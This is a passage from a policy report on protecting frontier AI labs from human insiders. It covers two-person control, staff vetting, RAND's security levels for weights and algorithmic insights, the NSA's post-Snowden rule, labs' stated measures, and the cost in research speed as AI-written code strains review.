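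This trap applies to honest mistakes. A malicious engineer won't correct her own sabotage, so even a lazy reviewer can't make things worse unless the lab has relaxed something else. For instance, it might stop reading its logs or give more people access because two-person control seems to cover the risk. Common-mode errors are also a danger if approvers get broad access to do their job. In the earlier example, adding 10 approvers with full reading rights to a list of 10 people would double the chance that someone on it becomes malicious. Requiring a second signature would prevent any of them from exporting weights alone, but not from leaving with an algorithmic insight.

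*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards shirk. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn added other ways a larger force could backfire, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that this had happened at American nuclear power plants. But he pointed out that such arguments only prove that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't show that extra guards, or a second approver, would bring no substantial benefit.

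### The NSA's rule after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA) had unusually strong reasons to make two-person control work. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million sensitive and classified documents from its systems between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. In June 2013 the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had a similar level of access (The Washington Times, 2013). At the invented annual rate of 0.1 per cent per person, a group that size would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one insider each year.

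Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that Alexander was considering a rule requiring two people with comparable authority and experience to be present whenever anyone accessed highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported that by July he was describing a "two-man rule" for system administrators. The rule became one of 40 security measures the NSA was meant to complete by June 2015.

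In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General checked seven of these measures at four sites. The NSA had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks, so if two people entered a room together, either could reach the machines.

The agency also had not shortened its access list. It did not know how many people had held special privileges before the leak, because the officials who tracked the number in a spreadsheet no longer had the file. It withdrew some users' privileges, made them reapply, and counted this as a reduction. The number of privileged users then kept rising. Managers called their progress "a good news story" and replied that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent.

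In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The same finding appears in the NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2022, almost nine years after the leak. The published findings concern rooms rather than software, and don't include how many sites fell short or whether anyone exploited the lapses. A lab could enforce approvals more consistently in software than the NSA did with doors and keys. But the NSA struggled with the simplest part of the rule even though it had money, legal authority and a recent disaster to motivate it.

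### Getting approvers to look

Telling approvers to think for themselves is unlikely to be enough, given how rarely the nurses did so, but the approval software could make them. Before showing the engineer's request to export a model, it could require the approver to enter which model the receiving data centre's staff expect and why, which she would have to find out from them. It would then compare her answer with the request. This takes longer than clicking a button, but it prevents priming because she commits to an answer before seeing the engineer's.

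Besides assigning approvers at random, the software could hide the approver's name until she has decided, so the engineer can't reassure her in a private message. Alexander's condition that both people have comparable authority is also worth copying, because researchers who study double-checking have seen junior nurses leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected.

Planted test requests would offset the rarity of real attacks. The security team files a harmful-looking request, such as an export to an unknown address, and checks whether the approver refuses it. The system blocks the operation whatever she decides. In the example, an approver would meet a real harmful request once in a thousand years. With one test a month, about one in every 18 requests she handles would be harmful or appear so. Airport security uses the same method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray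 images of real bags.

Tests also produce a catch rate, which nobody has published for an AI lab. Testing ten approvers once a month each would give 120 results a year. If they caught 60, their true catch rate on such requests would probably lie between 41 and 59 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether the control was working at all. But a good score would prove only that approvers recognise the attacks the security team thought of, and an approver recruited by a foreign intelligence service would also pass. The lab also has to count how often approvers refuse honest requests, because otherwise the easiest way to score well would be to refuse everything unusual.

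Finally, a lab can require fewer approvals. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the main barriers. All three get worse when approvers must sign off on trivial requests, and long review queues also slow research.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborns, appears to contradict this advice. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. But units that checked nothing did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, which would be strange if checking explained the difference. Some units may have introduced the limited checks after a run of errors, or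 may be more honest about reporting them. The survey is still a warning to any lab that shortens its list of protected operations, because nobody will check an operation that was wrongly left off, even if approvers pay more attention to the ones that remain.

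## What has been recommended and what the labs have adopted

Recommendations on both controls are based on expert judgement and government practice rather than on trials at AI labs. RAND's recommendations are the most specific. For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. Not all of them supported every measure. RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks because labs can compare themselves with them but cannot be certified for following them.

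### Model weights

Background checks and a two-person rule first appear in the benchmarks at SL3, the lowest level meant to stop insiders. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, provided they sign in with a hardware key and the system records what they do.

An SL3 lab checks the background of every employee. Everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems goes through "extensive screening" every six months, twice as often as the Department of Energy reviews people who handle nuclear weapons. Staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. To support this training, RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. Like the studies of convicted spies, the finding includes no comparison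 with loyal employees.

At SL3, a second person must approve any update to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this approval, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. More than two people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights, and they approve a fixed number of copies. Security staff must review other sensitive actions before they go ahead.

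RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

If nobody is on more than one list, the lists cover 170 people, fewer than the 200 in the earlier example of matching scrutiny to access. RAND's six-monthly screening would cover more people because it also includes those with access to other sensitive systems.

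The limit on output partly substitutes for a second approver, and unlike an approver's attention, it doesn't weaken after thousands of requests. RAND suggests that labs could give at most 50 accounts a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month each. A lone insider would then need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model. Because a compressed or partial copy could be enough for a thief, RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. At a tenth of the size, the lone insider would need about eight years, and all 50 accounts together would need two months. A lab is unlikely to have 50 disloyal researchers, but an outside hacker might take over many accounts at once.

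For SL4, RAND recommends an insider programme with two tiers. Everyone with access to the company's internal network or code would come under a programme like the one the US government requires for classified information. People with direct access to the weights would come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND adds some monitoring of these employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. It also recommends occasional integrity tests because some forms have deterred misconduct, although it concedes that nobody knows how well such tests predict it.

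At SL4, guards and digital systems must prevent even a pair of people from physically reaching the protected machines without further approval. This rule protects against collusion, for example between two employees whom the same foreign service has recruited. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that several people can see and block them. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

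At SL4, RAND recommends that a lab vet its investors as well as its employees, because investors might press it to relax security. The lab should also tell staff how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official. The security team should be able to veto decisions about products and working conditions that could weaken security. These are the only measures in the benchmarks that directly address executives' power to overrule their own reviewers.

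At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, whatever their rank or authorisation. Several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten or blackmail. In 2024, RAND wrote that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force exists to make it attainable.

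### Algorithmic insights

RAND's second study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, has its own five levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. It describes what a lab would have to do to protect an insight from each class, without saying that any lab should do it. The levels build on those for weights, but a lab may choose a different level for each asset. If a lab protected its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, an employee would need several approvals to copy a model but could learn the method for training it with no second person involved.

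ISL2 calls for training, an orderly exit procedure and whistleblower protection. Teams limit sensitive research to the people who need it, but only through custom and managers' judgement.

ISL3 adds screening for new staff in relevant roles, such as security and research that involves many insights. The lab can use a commercial service or, where available, a government one. Software tracks each person's access and raises an alert when the pattern changes sharply. Security staff also make random checks of desks and devices. The lab splits its most sensitive encryption keys so that no one can use them alone, but staff can still read most insights without a second person.

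Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how that data affects another team's efficient training recipe. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader gives her a summary. At ISL3, a colleague inside the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. That colleague acts as a second person, deciding what may leave the compartment while answering her question.

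Starting at ISL4, any access to the most sensitive insights requires two people. The later start makes sense because researchers use insights all day, while staff only occasionally need to copy a model's weights. If nobody could open a design document alone, the rule would affect almost every hour of researchers' work.

ISL4 also requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose every relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or coercion. They need approval for international travel, and the lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Staff can connect remotely only from a few approved offices, and guards may search bags and clothing at the exit. A surveillance programme combines data on door access, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Developers who work with sensitive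 insights cannot use AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers.

One ISL4 measure adds a second person after the fact by requiring people with high privileges to take holidays and change duties periodically. Somebody else then does their work for a while and may notice irregularities, such as a hidden change to a training pipeline that an approver missed. The measure would do little about the theft of a memorised insight, which leaves no trace for the replacement to find.

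At ISL5, only people who have been cleared under a single country's system or passed an equivalent check may work with the most sensitive insights. They work in one compartment, never remotely, and may not discuss the insights outside approved rooms, even in private conversation. The lab may forbid some travel and may require staff to live on or next to the site. Two people must handle any physical transfer of data between compartments and check the storage device before and after.

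Some lower-level measures would have been more useful in the known cases than background checks or two-person control. Linwei Ding got Google's secrets past its monitoring by copying them from sensitive documents into an application Google didn't manage, which ISL3 limits. The fingerprint or face scan that ISL4 requires at high-risk doors would have stopped a colleague from scanning Ding's badge for him. ISL4 also calls for sensors that detect hidden radios, and these might have found the recorder at OpenAI if it transmitted.

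The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security deserves investment. They disagreed more about soundproofed rooms and shielded facilities. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against a major state. Each group favoured the methods it knew, and no trial exists that could show which group is right.

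### Where the recommendations agree and differ

Writing about the integrity of models in a report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne are much less specific about staff screening than about multi-party authorisation. They call for stronger insider threat programmes but do not say whom to screen or how often.

Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating background checks when someone's access changes, while RAND's 2024 study recommends repeating them every six months. The two schedules complement each other because a check at promotion comes just before the person could do more harm, while a regular one can pick up debts or foreign contacts that appear years later.

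| What is protected, and at which level | Screening | Two-person control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, SL3 | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Changes to sensitive code; several approvers for every copy of the full weights |
| Weights, SL4 | Adds a programme like the military's for staff with direct access, and integrity tests | No individual or pair can reach the machines without further approval |
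| Weights, SL5 | Adds physical protection and counterintelligence support for key staff | Every interaction with the system |
| Insights, ISL3 | New staff in relevant roles | Use of the most sensitive encryption keys |
| Insights, ISL4 | Adds reports of relationships, approval for travel, and surveillance | All access to the most sensitive insights |
| Insights, ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check | Physical transfers between compartments |
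| Integrity of models, no levels | Stronger insider threat programmes | Changes to training data and filters; release of a model |

The documents all recommend that no one person be able to complete the most dangerous operations alone. But which operations are most dangerous depends on the asset being protected, so a lab that followed only one of the documents would leave gaps.

Experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 study also disagreed about how many people need access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. This question may matter more than the choice of screening method, given how much a shorter access list reduced the risk in the earlier example.

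### Official texts and who has to obey them

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, includes measures against insiders in its chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign it agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, and of those with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. They also agree to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code covers fewer people than RAND's SL3, which calls for checks on everyone, and it lets each company decide how thorough the checks are.

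Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims. But the EU's AI Act legally requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duty as the others but must show compliance another way.

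California has made some voluntary promises legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe background checks or a second approver, so it requires them only of companies that commit to them in their frameworks.

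The US government has offered labs help without imposing a duty on them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is addressed to cabinet members and agency heads. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Help could include sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in which testers play the attacker, improving the protection of data centres and assisting with staff vetting. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the officials responsible as the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency, who acts through the agency's AI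 Security Center.

The officials' 120-day deadline ended on 3 October 2026. No company has to join a partnership or accept help with vetting. That help could range from advice on what to ask applicants, which a commercial screening firm can already give, to a search of intelligence files, which only a government can make.

An earlier RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It drew on them to develop four options for AI and assessed the strengths and weaknesses of each.

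| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood that labs comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

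The last option includes wider access to government vetting programmes and the partnerships in NSPM-11. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and apply to each option as a whole, so they don't mean government vetting itself is ineffective. A search of intelligence files would be equally informative under any of the four options. The last option is weak because the labs most in need of help could decline it, and nobody would check what the others did with the results. Mitch and colleagues add that strict legal standards could burden small firms and slow innovation, and they think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become.

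Banerjee and Aarne also prefer voluntary measures. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security frameworks for labs, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where labs and security agencies share intelligence about threats. They also want teams from the intelligence agencies to test labs' systems by attacking them. These tests could show whether two-person control works in practice, which a written framework cannot.

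### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has made the clearest public claim about two-person control. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it activated protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). By its own account, these included more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic has not described how it chooses approvers or how often they refuse.

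Under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 would include robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, or insiders working for a state. Two-party authorisation may still stop some of these insiders, since it applies to the systems they use, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee with authorised access, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

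OpenAI also self-reported a similar rule in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure. It said that several people must approve access to sensitive resources such as model weights, and that an internal service manages permissions, which expire after a time.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after concerns about foreign spying. Unnamed people close to the company said it had introduced stricter vetting of staff, fingerprint scans at some doors and a rule that systems may connect to the internet only with explicit permission. It had also limited who could discuss certain projects. While the model later called o1 was in development, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before talking about it in shared offices. Such reporting is more independent than a company's own statement, but it doesn't verify the measures as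 an inspection would. It is consistent with the later account of OpenAI's shared code repository, because a company can guard its newest projects closely while most of its staff can still read the rest of its code.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have mostly made promises about what they would do. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could help make biological or chemical weapons, and up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Since the SL2 benchmark leaves out insiders, a lab could meet the first recommendation without screening anyone or requiring a second approver.

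Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, promises to limit access to a core research team if a model reaches its "high" risk threshold, and to a small number of experts if it reaches the "critical" one. It does not say how many people would have access in either case. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 promises security that would stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. It does not say whether staff vetting or two-person approval will be part of that security.

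| Company | What it has said about insiders | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-party authorisation for access to weights (2025) | Self-report |
| OpenAI | Approval by several people for access to weights (2024) | Self-report |
| OpenAI | Stricter vetting and closed project groups (2025) | Press report from unnamed people |
| Google DeepMind | Security matched to RAND's levels as models become more dangerous (2025) | Promise |
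| Meta | Access limited to a small team for risky models (2025) | Promise |
| xAI | Protection from motivated attackers without state backing (2025) | Promise |

None of these statements has been independently checked. Auditors found gaps in the NSA's two-person access after Snowden, which is a good reason to want a check. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for one in which a skilled outside team attacks the lab's systems using an employee's credentials. A lab could publish a short summary of the result, such as how many attempts to copy weights without approval succeeded, without revealing the testers' methods.

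### Outside evaluators with inside access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators to examine their work. Evaluators with access like an employee's are insiders by CISA's definition, even if another organization pays them. They could leak an algorithmic insight as easily as a researcher could, and may visit several competing labs.

Starting at SL3, RAND's benchmarks would bar outside services from accessing the weights, and at SL4 the ban also covers the protected machines. Any supplier whose staff could see sensitive material must have security comparable to the lab's own, which would imply the same background checks. Outside evaluators could still run most tests through a restricted interface, but work that examines the weights themselves would be harder to arrange. RAND notes that much of the existing software for studying a model's inner workings needs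 full access to the weights.

Vetting evaluators also creates a conflict of interest that doesn't arise with employees. If the lab does the screening, it can reject a critic by citing a security concern that no outsider can examine. If the evaluator's own organisation does it, the lab has to trust a check it cannot inspect. A government agency could screen evaluators for every lab under one set of rules, perhaps through the vetting help envisaged in NSPM-11. Two-person control is easier to apply fairly. The lab can require a second approver for an evaluator's critical operations, as it does for its own engineers, as long as the approver can refuse a dangerous export but not a test that might embarrass the lab.

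## The cost in research speed

Background checks slow research by delaying or discouraging recruits before they start work. Two-person control takes time from existing staff whenever they attempt a protected operation. Compartmentalisation limits the number of people to vet and supervise, but it also prevents researchers from learning from work they don't have access to.

| Source of delay | What causes it | Who loses time |
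|---|---|---|
| Late starts | Background checks | New staff and the teams waiting for them |
| Smaller pool of candidates | Background checks | Recruiters, and teams with unfilled posts |
| Suspension during an inquiry | Continuous vetting | Staff whom a check has flagged |
| Review work | Two-person control | Approvers |
| Waiting for an answer | Two-person control | Researchers who file requests |
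| Idle computers | Two-person control | Teams with reserved chips |
| Ideas that don't spread | Compartmentalisation | Everyone outside the compartment |

### Hiring and clearance delays

An ordinary commercial check usually takes days or a few weeks. Most researchers have to give notice to their old employer anyway, so the lab loses almost no working time if the check starts when the candidate accepts the job. Government clearances cause long delays, but RAND's framework for algorithmic insights reserves them for the strictest level.

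The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most US clearance investigations. Employees of defence contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the agency's latest figures, reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation takes 97, and adjudication, the decision on whether to grant the clearance, takes 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Hiring more investigators would therefore address less than half of the delay.

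Government-wide figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk posts in January to March 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025. High-risk posts include those that need a Top Secret clearance.

| Measure | Top Secret and other high-risk posts | Secret and other moderate-risk posts |
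|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90 per cent of cases | 148 days | 85 days |
| Government's target | 75 days | 40 days |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work | 24 days | 11 days |

These figures are not fully reliable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not accurately record how long their clearances took. GAO also found that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose consistently from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, so the improvement is recent and may not last.

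The preliminary decision matters most to an AI lab. Officials look at the application form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative records, then let the person begin while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the people the government vets can start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

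Suppose a lab hires 100 researchers a year. If each had to wait 243 days for a clearance before starting, about 67 would be waiting at any one time. If each could start after waiting 24 days for a preliminary decision, about 7 would be waiting. New researchers could then run small experiments until the investigation finished, with no access to model weights or major training runs.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart called US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry. The figures support her if a lab keeps people out until the final decision, but much less if new staff can do useful work while they wait. For that, the lab needs work that is safe to give them. At a lab where most engineers can read most of the code, a newcomer admitted on a preliminary decision would have access to nearly everything.

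A strict check also reduces the number of people a lab can hire. LawAI, a think tank, examined how the US government could recruit AI specialists in an emergency. Its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that clearances exclude people who are not US citizens, which would rule out many of the staff at AI labs. It adds that the rules on drug use may disqualify or discourage applicants from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. Nobody has estimated how many AI researchers would turn down a lab job for the same reason. They could easily join a rival with lighter checks, so the lab with the strictest checks would lose the most researchers.

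Continuous vetting takes little of most employees' time, but it can delay the work of the few it flags. At the meeting where officials presented the new clearance times, contractors complained that an unresolved alert can keep someone from moving to another project, and that nobody could tell them how long it would take to resolve. The government's backlog of alerts that need an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

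An AI lab could have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the earlier example of a lab that screens the 200 staff in its most sensitive roles, the screen flags about 20 innocent people. If each stays off sensitive work for a week, the lab loses 20 person-weeks out of 10,400 a year, or 0.2 per cent. If each inquiry takes six months, the loss is 5 per cent. A lab that introduces continuous vetting therefore needs enough reviewers to clear people quickly.

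### What approvals cost

A lab can calculate how much research time two-person control takes up if it knows how many operations need approval, how long each review takes and how much time the requester loses while waiting. In an invented example, 200 researchers work 8,000 hours and launch 4,000 experiments in one week. Each approval takes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time and causes 2 hours of unproductive waiting.

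If 2 per cent of launches need approval, the lab has 80 requests to deal with. They take 20 hours of review and 160 hours of waiting, so the lab loses 180 hours, or 2.25 per cent of its working time. The general formula is:

share of working time lost = s × N × (r + w) / H

Here s is the share of launches that need approval, N is the number of launches, r and w are the hours of review and of waiting per approval, and H is the total hours worked.

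| Share of launches that need approval | Approvals per week | Hours of review | Hours of waiting | Share of working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 20 | 160 | 2.25% |
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 800 | 11.25% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 112.5% |

If all 4,000 weekly launches needed approval, the lab would lose 9,000 hours a week, more than its researchers work in total. Each experiment would take an average of 4.25 hours of work instead of two, so the same researchers could launch only about 1,880 a week, less than half as many as before. The rule can therefore slow research very little or cut it by more than half, depending on how many operations the lab decides to protect.

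Waiting makes up eight-ninths of the loss, so a lab gains more by answering requests sooner than by reviewing them faster. Researchers can also do other work while they wait. If they lose only half an hour to switching tasks, approvals take 0.75 per cent of the week when 2 per cent of launches need them, but still take 37.5 per cent when every launch does.

The wait depends on how busy the approvers are. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

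average time = 1 / (m − a)

Here m is the number of requests an approver can handle in an hour, and a is the number that arrive. An approver who needs 15 minutes per request can handle 4 an hour. If 1.8 an hour arrive, she is busy 45 per cent of the time and answers after 27 minutes on average. If arrivals double to 3.6 an hour, she is busy 90 per cent of the time and answers after two and a half hours on average, more than five times as long.

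Quick answers therefore require approvers with time to spare. In the example, the lab could take one qualified person off other work for the week to handle all 80 requests. Two requests would arrive each hour, and she would answer each after half an hour on average. The lab would lose 80 hours, or 1 per cent, made up of her 40 hours and 40 hours of researchers' waiting. That is less than half the time lost when busy colleagues fit reviews around their own work. The lab could still pick a different approver at random each day, with a deputy for requests from the approver's own team.

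### How long reviews take at software companies

The two-hour wait is an assumption, but software companies have measured a similar kind of wait in ordinary code review. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that Google's median time from submission to acceptance was under four hours, and a later study of eight large open-source projects in which the median was under 24 hours.

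Companies treat a day as the longest wait for code review that engineers will tolerate. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, and at Meta reviews start to feel slow after about 24 hours, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). Palantir, a data analysis company, asks reviewers to respond within hours. Volunteers working on the Linux operating system may wait more than a week. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites a study in which slow responses were the main complaint about code review at Microsoft.

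Engineers work on other things during most of that time, so these figures overstate the work lost to delays. If researchers in the example lost four hours to each of the 80 approvals, the weekly loss would be 4.25 per cent, or 8.25 per cent if they lost a full eight-hour day to each.

Research teams may review code more slowly than software companies do. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for scientists, found that most receive a first response within a week, but many wait four to seven days. Even without any rule against insiders, 84 per cent of those surveyed spend up to five hours a week, or an eighth of a 40-hour week, reviewing other people's code.

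Labs already review code, so a lab that adapts those reviews for two-person control would add only the time taken by the stricter requirements, such as an approver whom the author did not choose. Those requirements could still slow work down. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how authors at Meta select reviewers from a list ranked by software. An author can pick someone who knows the code and has time that afternoon. An approver drawn at random may need an hour to understand what a close colleague would grasp in ten minutes, and published review times do not include that hour.

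### What happened to review when output doubled

These delays mostly date from when people wrote code by hand. AI agents now write far more of it, and somebody has to review what they write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for others to review and merge into the shared code.

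The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. The researchers could not assign AI tools at random, so they cannot say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

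The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

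The fall in comments does not prove that reviewers stopped looking, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But reviewers had twice as much to read, and nothing suggests that their time for reviewing doubled too. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same authors. Towards the end of the study, the company began to let software approve some changes, which probably hid part of the delay.

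The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This suggests that ordinary quality held up, although He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects. The result is not evidence of safety from insiders, because developers undo changes that visibly break something, which a competent backdoor would not do.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell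 below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, before agents existed, so AI explains only part of the difference.

Many code changes now merge too quickly for anyone to read them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7 per cent of accepted agent-written pull requests in the open-source projects it studied merged within six minutes. Accepted requests that drew any review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. That is close to the wait in the example, though software wrote some of the comments.

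An AI lab with strict two-person control cannot respond to pressure by reducing human review, as this software company did, because the system blocks each controlled action until a second person approves it. The pressure would instead lengthen queues or lead people to approve requests without thinking about them. If AI doubled the number of launches in the example to 8,000 a week, approvals for 2 per cent of them would take 360 hours, or 4.5 per cent of working time, even if each wait stayed at two hours. The waits would also grow longer as approvers became busier.

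AI might also shorten the reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed use AI to understand a change or guide their review. But the results do not suggest that AI removes the difficulty of reviewing so much more code, and developers also spend time checking whether the AI's comments are right. Waiting for approval may slow researchers less, because a researcher who directs several agents can turn to another one while a request is pending. Qualified approvers' time would then be the scarcest resource, and a lab could save it only by keeping the list of protected operations short.

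### Idle computers and ideas that don't spread

A wait for approval can also leave chips unused. At the price of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, a team that has reserved 10,000 chips loses $40,000 in two hours. Labs can avoid most of this loss by having researchers request approval while the previous job is still running, and by running other approved work on the cluster until the answer comes. Crashes are harder to handle because large runs fail at all hours. If the code, data and settings still match their approved hashes, the system can restart the run without new approval. An engineer needs new approval only when fixing the fault requires a change.

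The loss from compartmentalisation is harder to see, because researchers don't request access to work they have never heard of. Reuters' investigation of OpenAI, which NDTV carried, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

In an invented example, four teams share a lab's computing power equally, and one finds a way to get the same results with 8 per cent less. If the other three hear of it three months late, they waste 8 per cent of their computing power for a quarter of the year, or 1.5 per cent of the lab's annual total. With ten such discoveries a year, the lab would waste about 15 per cent. Together, the ten savings would cut the computing power the lab needs by a little over half in a year, which is slower than the historical trend of halving every eight months.

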